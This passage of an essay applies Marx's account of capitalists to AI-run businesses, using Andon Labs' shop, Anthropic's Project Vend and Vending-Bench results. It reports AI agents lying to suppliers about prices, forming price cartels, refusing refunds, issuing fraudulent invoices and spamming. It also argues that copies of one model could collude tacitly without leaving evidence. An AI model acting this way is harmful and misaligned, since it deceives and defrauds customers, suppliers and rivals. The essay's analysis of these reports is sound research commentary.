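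Parent also has a motive to cut its connection to Orphan, since owning Orphan could make it liable for Orphan's accidents. Human owners have long divided their businesses for similar reasons. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who had spread his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court refused to hold him personally liable on the claim as first drafted. An AI system that could copy itself might divide its business much faster. It could give the risky work to copies that owned almost nothing and have them secretly send back their earnings, while each looked like an independent contractor.

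Fagan uses this possibility to argue that making AI systems legal persons would not solve the problem. A system that could own property and owe tax would have the same reason as a human owner to hide behind untraceable copies. This is also a difficulty for Delaware's sponsors, because the owners most likely to register an AIC are those with the least to hide. Courts can sometimes look through a chain of companies, or make a successor pay its predecessor's debts, but they need evidence connecting one company to the next.

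For AI systems that nobody can trace, Fagan proposes a rule of first possession. If the software runs on a server that one person or firm uses exclusively, that person or firm owns it. If it runs on a large cloud service, it belongs to the first party to break its encryption and take control, who then becomes liable for its taxes and accidents. Where capture costs too much, he suggests a bounty. For example, if an AI system is worth $30,000 and costs $50,000 to capture, the bounty would have to be more than $20,000 to make capture worthwhile.

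An untraceable system can hold digital money without a court's help, since some payment networks let anyone with the right passcode move the money. In Pashukanis's terms, the system has possession without being a legal subject. This may be enough to run a newsletter, but running a mill requires a claim to land that the neighbours respect and wage contracts that both sides can enforce. Even the digital money is safe only as long as the passcode is, because the system can't sue anyone who takes the money. Under Fagan's rule, a person who broke in and took over the system would become its lawful owner.

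## Where an AI-run firm differs from a capitalist

On its website, Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells art prints, books, games and candles, calls itself the city's first "AI-owned" boutique, and a message to customers is signed "Luna, Owner". Luna is an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and it legally owns nothing. Andon Market is an AI-run firm, but it belongs to Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of businesses to see what they do.

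### A shop and a fridge

Andon Labs opened the shop in April 2026 and gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over three years, so the $100,000 would cover a little over 13 months of rent. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two people. It chooses the stock, sets the prices and deals with suppliers, while the attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) calls Luna in effect the chief executive.

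Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and they were right. By September the shop was losing money, as was a café that another agent runs for Andon Labs in Stockholm. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by the company, attributes the losses largely to rent and wages. The staff seem content, according to Schäfer in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*.

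In August, Luna decided to dismiss an attendant who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna only recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Andon Labs is the attendants' legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

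In an earlier, smaller experiment in early 2025, Andon Labs helped Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad in Anthropic's office. The agent's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. Anthropic reports that after an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced the end of discount codes but was offering them again within days.

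The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went better. Newer models ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius also began reporting to an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and Seymour Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Wall Street Journal reporters testing their own machine persuaded it to give away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

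The owner's seven functions divide between people and AI systems in much the same way in both businesses.

| Function | Andon Market | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Directing production | Luna | Claudius |
| Choosing investments | Andon Labs chose to open a shop, and Luna chooses the stock | The two companies chose the sites, and Claudius chose the stock |
| Monitoring managers | Andon Labs | Seymour Cash, with people above it |
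| Supplying capital and bearing losses | Andon Labs and its investors | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| Holding legal title | Andon Labs | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| Receiving the residual | Andon Labs, if there is any | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| Consuming it | The people who own Andon Labs | The people who own the two companies |

Luna is therefore in the position of Marx's salaried manager, though it has no salary. The capitalist is Andon Labs, a ten-person company backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. The company would say the shop also serves research, and it may be willing to cover the losses for either purpose. A neighbouring shop with the same sales but no such backer would have to close, so Andon Market is better evidence of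 how an agent runs a shop than of how such a shop would fare under competition.

### Aims from training

The reluctant mill owner came to act like his greedy neighbour because other mills would otherwise have ruined him. Claudius was given the aim of making a profit in a sentence of text, and its earlier training often overrode that instruction. Anthropic suspects that the agents made soft business decisions because it had trained the models to be helpful, so they behaved like a friend "who just wants to be nice".

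More recent models pursue profit much harder. In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500, runs a vending business for a year, and tries to end with as much money as possible. In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the earnings and conduct of recent models.

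| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers but rejected collusion about thirty times |

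For some of the lies, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claimed to a new supplier that its old supplier had charged it these lower prices. For example, it said that a can of cola that had cost it about $1.20 had cost $0.95.

These agents had the same task and the same starting money, so the differences in their conduct probably come from training. This seems to count against the idea that a position determines what its occupant does, though Marx's argument predicts similar conduct only where rivals punish anything else, and GPT-6 Astra came first while behaving honestly. Other results hint that good behaviour can reduce earnings. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a model that deceived less than its predecessors also earned less. Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to join cartels, earned $1,947 less than Claude Opus 5, but that gap is smaller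 than the margin of error on Claude Opus 5's average alone ($2,094). As TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions, none of this proves that the models would act the same way in a live business.

Making money by a deadline is also a different aim from accumulation. An agent trying to maximize its bank balance on the last day of the year should stop buying stock shortly before then, at which point it is hoarding, like Marx's miser. Something like this happened with real money in late 2026, in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 and 77 hours for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost $256. GPT-6.2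 Astra came first with the smallest loss, $89, although it sold nothing.

GPT-6.2 Astra concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable course, though 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that it did so more from pessimism than from data. This pessimism helped it over 77 hours, but a mill owner who invested nothing for ten years would end up without a mill.

The human or corporate owner of an AI-run firm can correct for all this. If a soft-hearted agent loses money, the owner can rewrite its instructions or switch to a different model, and competition gives the owner a reason to do so. Anthropic suggests that developers might one day train models specifically to run businesses, rewarding sound decisions. Such training would deliberately shape agents in the way Marx thought growing up under capitalism shaped manufacturers, and it might produce a purer personification of capital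 than any of them. So even though an agent's aims come from a different source, the analogy is soon restored if someone is choosing the agent. In an ownerless firm nobody chooses the agent, and one with the wrong aims would fail as the stubborn mill owner did.

### What an AI system can lose

Marx's ruined manufacturers lost their factories and sometimes came back to manage them for wages, but when Claudius failed, Anthropic gave it a newer model and a second machine. *On Running a Real Business*, a text in Luna's voice on the shop's website, expresses gratitude to Andon Labs for "a real lease, real employees, real consequences", though most of the consequences would fall on others. If the shop closed, Andon Labs would have to deal with the rest of the lease, and the attendants would eventually need other jobs. Luna might stop running, but other people would go on using the Claude models.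 Whether Luna would lose anything depends on whether it has interests of its own. The text is poor evidence that it does, because a language model can write in the voice of a shopkeeper whether or not it cares about the shop.

A threat might still change an agent's conduct. In one Arena contest, the instructions included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, hugobowne notes in *Andon Labs*. Isolating the threat's effect would require a second contest with the same models and no threat.

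Other agents have shown little urgency. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), experimenters gave seven agents $300 each and an unlocked computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Nearly all of them told their software to wait for most of that time, and one waited for more than 40 hours without a break. The agents earned nothing. The experimenters paid about $2,800 for the computing, nearly eight times what the agents spent on their businesses. Unlike these agents, a human owner has to cover his own living costs, even when he is idle.

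An owner with nothing to lose personally may also take too much risk. Suppose 1,000 firms have £10,000 each, and each can stake it all on a venture that is equally likely to return £22,000 or nothing. The average gain is 10 per cent. An owner who lives off the firm would probably refuse, but an agent that cares only about the average would accept every time. If all the firms accept five times in a row, about 31 are left, with some £515,000 each. Together they have about £16 million, whereas 1,000 cautious firms that earned a safe 5 per cent each round would have £12.8 million.

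So far capital seems to do better without the fear of ruin, but after ten rounds only about one bold firm is likely to be left, and there is more than a one in three chance that none is. Bankruptcy removes reckless firms only after they have lost the money, whereas fear stops an owner from risking it. An AI owner would need a substitute for that fear, such as an instruction never to stake more than a tenth of its capital. Unless somebody supplies one, the analogy with the capitalist fails here. The calculation also understates the risk of losing all the bold firms, because it assumes that their ventures succeed or fail independently. If all 1,000 made the same bet, there would be an even chance of losing them all in the first round.

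### Two mills run by copies

Firms that use the same model may well make the same bet. Anthropic found that Seymour Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots, which it thought unsurprising because both ran on the same underlying model. Neither identified a problem with the onion contract. In its report on the first phase, Anthropic had warned that mishaps could cascade through an economy where many agents rely on similar models.

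Copies of an AI system might also stop competing. Suppose that if two mills both buy the faster machines, the price falls from £100 to £84 a bale, leaving each mill a profit of £4 on each of its 2,000 bales. The table shows one mill's yearly profit.

| | The other mill keeps its old looms | The other mill buys machines |
|---|---|---|
| This mill keeps its old looms | £10,000 | −£2,000 |
| This mill buys machines | £16,000 | £8,000 |

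A human owner who cannot know what his rival will do should buy the new machines, because he makes £16,000 instead of £10,000 if his rival keeps the old looms, and £8,000 instead of losing £2,000 if his rival buys too. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with £8,000. If copies of one model run both mills, and each knows it, each can expect the other to make the same decision, so only the two matching outcomes are possible. Keeping the old looms gives each mill £10,000 and buying machines gives each £8,000, so both keep the looms. They have formed a cartel without communicating, and a court would find no agreement between them.

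Real agents have so far colluded in the ordinary way, by making proposals to each other. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start fixing prices in the Arena. In another set of simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer dependent on it for supplies.

Copies of the same model might not always collude. They would have different instructions, records and owners, and either might not know that its rival was a copy. Seymour Cash, acting as chief executive, turned down about one in nine of Claudius's requests. Training can also make a model refuse to collude, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5. And a third mill run by a human or a different model could buy the machines and undersell both copies, just as the first mill owner undersold the second.

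If copies of one AI system ran a whole trade, the analogy with a capitalist would be much weaker, because pressure from rivals is what made owners functionaries. Nobody would install the new machines, customers would pay £100 a bale instead of £84, and the human owners would each be £2,000 richer. Marx considered a similar case in chapter 25 of *Capital*, where he writes that the merging of firms would reach its limit only when a single capitalist or company held all the capital in a society. Such an owner would have no competitor to make it accumulate, so whether it continued to do so would depend on what it wanted.

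### Whether capital needs a ruling class

Capitalists also act together outside the market. They fund parties, sit on commissions and petition Parliament, as the Staffordshire potters did. AI systems can't vote and don't belong to clubs. Whether that matters depends on why governments protect capital, a question Ralph Miliband and Nicos Poulantzas debated in the *New Left Review* from 1969.

Miliband, a political theorist in London, had just published *The State in Capitalist Society*. He documented that ministers, judges and senior civil servants in Western countries came mostly from well-off families, shared the outlook of businessmen and listened to them more readily than to trade unions. Poulantzas praised the evidence but argued that the state serves capital because of its place in a capitalist economy, and that officials would do much the same whatever their backgrounds. He thought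 the state serves capitalists best when they do not run it themselves, since it can then override some of them for the good of the rest. For example, it can impose a limit on working hours that no manufacturer could afford to adopt alone. Miliband replied that this reduced the people who run the state to functionaries of the system and made it hard to explain why governments differed.

The American sociologist Fred Block gave Poulantzas's side a clearer mechanism in 1977. Governments need tax revenue and voters need jobs, and both depend on investment. If owners expect lower profits, they each invest less for their own reasons, and politicians soon notice. The pension funds that sold British government bonds under Liz Truss didn't need to coordinate. AI systems that manage money could put the same pressure on a government without holding political opinions, and would probably do it faster.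 On this view, capital does not require owners who form a social class, so the analogy between AI systems and capitalists still holds.

However, Block's mechanism works only for firms that an economy already depends on. A government that abolished AI-run boutiques tomorrow would lose almost no votes or tax revenue. To become large, AI owners would first need laws that let them keep property, and somebody has to want those laws and argue for them. The people who drafted the Delaware bill for AI-managed companies had money and office at stake. Miliband's account fits this early stage better than Block's. An ownerless firm would be especially vulnerable because it has no shareholders to complain if the state takes its profits. The retired teacher whose pension depends on the mill can vote, and so can the mill's employees, but the employees might prefer a new owner.

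### Needs and scruples

Human owners have limits and attachments that their role does not require. They get tired, want to be liked in their town and grow fond of longtime employees. Most of these traits slow accumulation a little. Engels gave away money that could have bought machinery, and Owen kept paying wages while his mill stood idle. An AI owner whose only purpose was accumulation would do neither.

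Current experiments show people acting as a check of this kind. Andon Labs guarantees the attendants' pay however badly Luna runs the shop, and people reviewed the dismissal before it took effect. Agents have done worse when fewer rules bound them. In Bottleneck Labs' test, an agent running on the model Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Another agent collected about 780 addresses from job seekers' posts and spammed them. The experimenters voided every invoice and closed the accounts. A human swindler might have sent the same invoices, but he would have risked prison and his neighbours' disapproval. In Andon Labs' later test, people supplied the restraint by writing rules that banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds.

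A Marxist can reply that competition had weakened the check provided by human owners' scruples long before anyone thought of replacing owners. Staffordshire pottery owners had scruples about the long hours children worked, but this did not shorten the hours. If such scruples make no important difference, removing them would do no harm.

Competition leaves some owners more freedom than others, as Robert Owen's shorter working day showed. A mill owner with £4,000 to spare might spend it on a carriage, a school or higher wages, while an AI owner that cared only about growth would spend it on looms. In a trade where keeping up with rivals takes nearly all the profit, replacing the owner with an AI would change almost nothing for the spinners. They would feel the change most if the owner held a patent and had no rivals to fear.

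If copies of one model stopped competing with each other, they would have at least as much freedom from competitive pressure as the patent holder. The Marxist reply assumes rivals, so it would not apply to them, and the treatment of their workers would depend on the goals the model's makers had trained into it. That training could include scruples, but those of Claude Opus 5.5 were partial. It refused to collude about thirty times while lying to its suppliers about prices.
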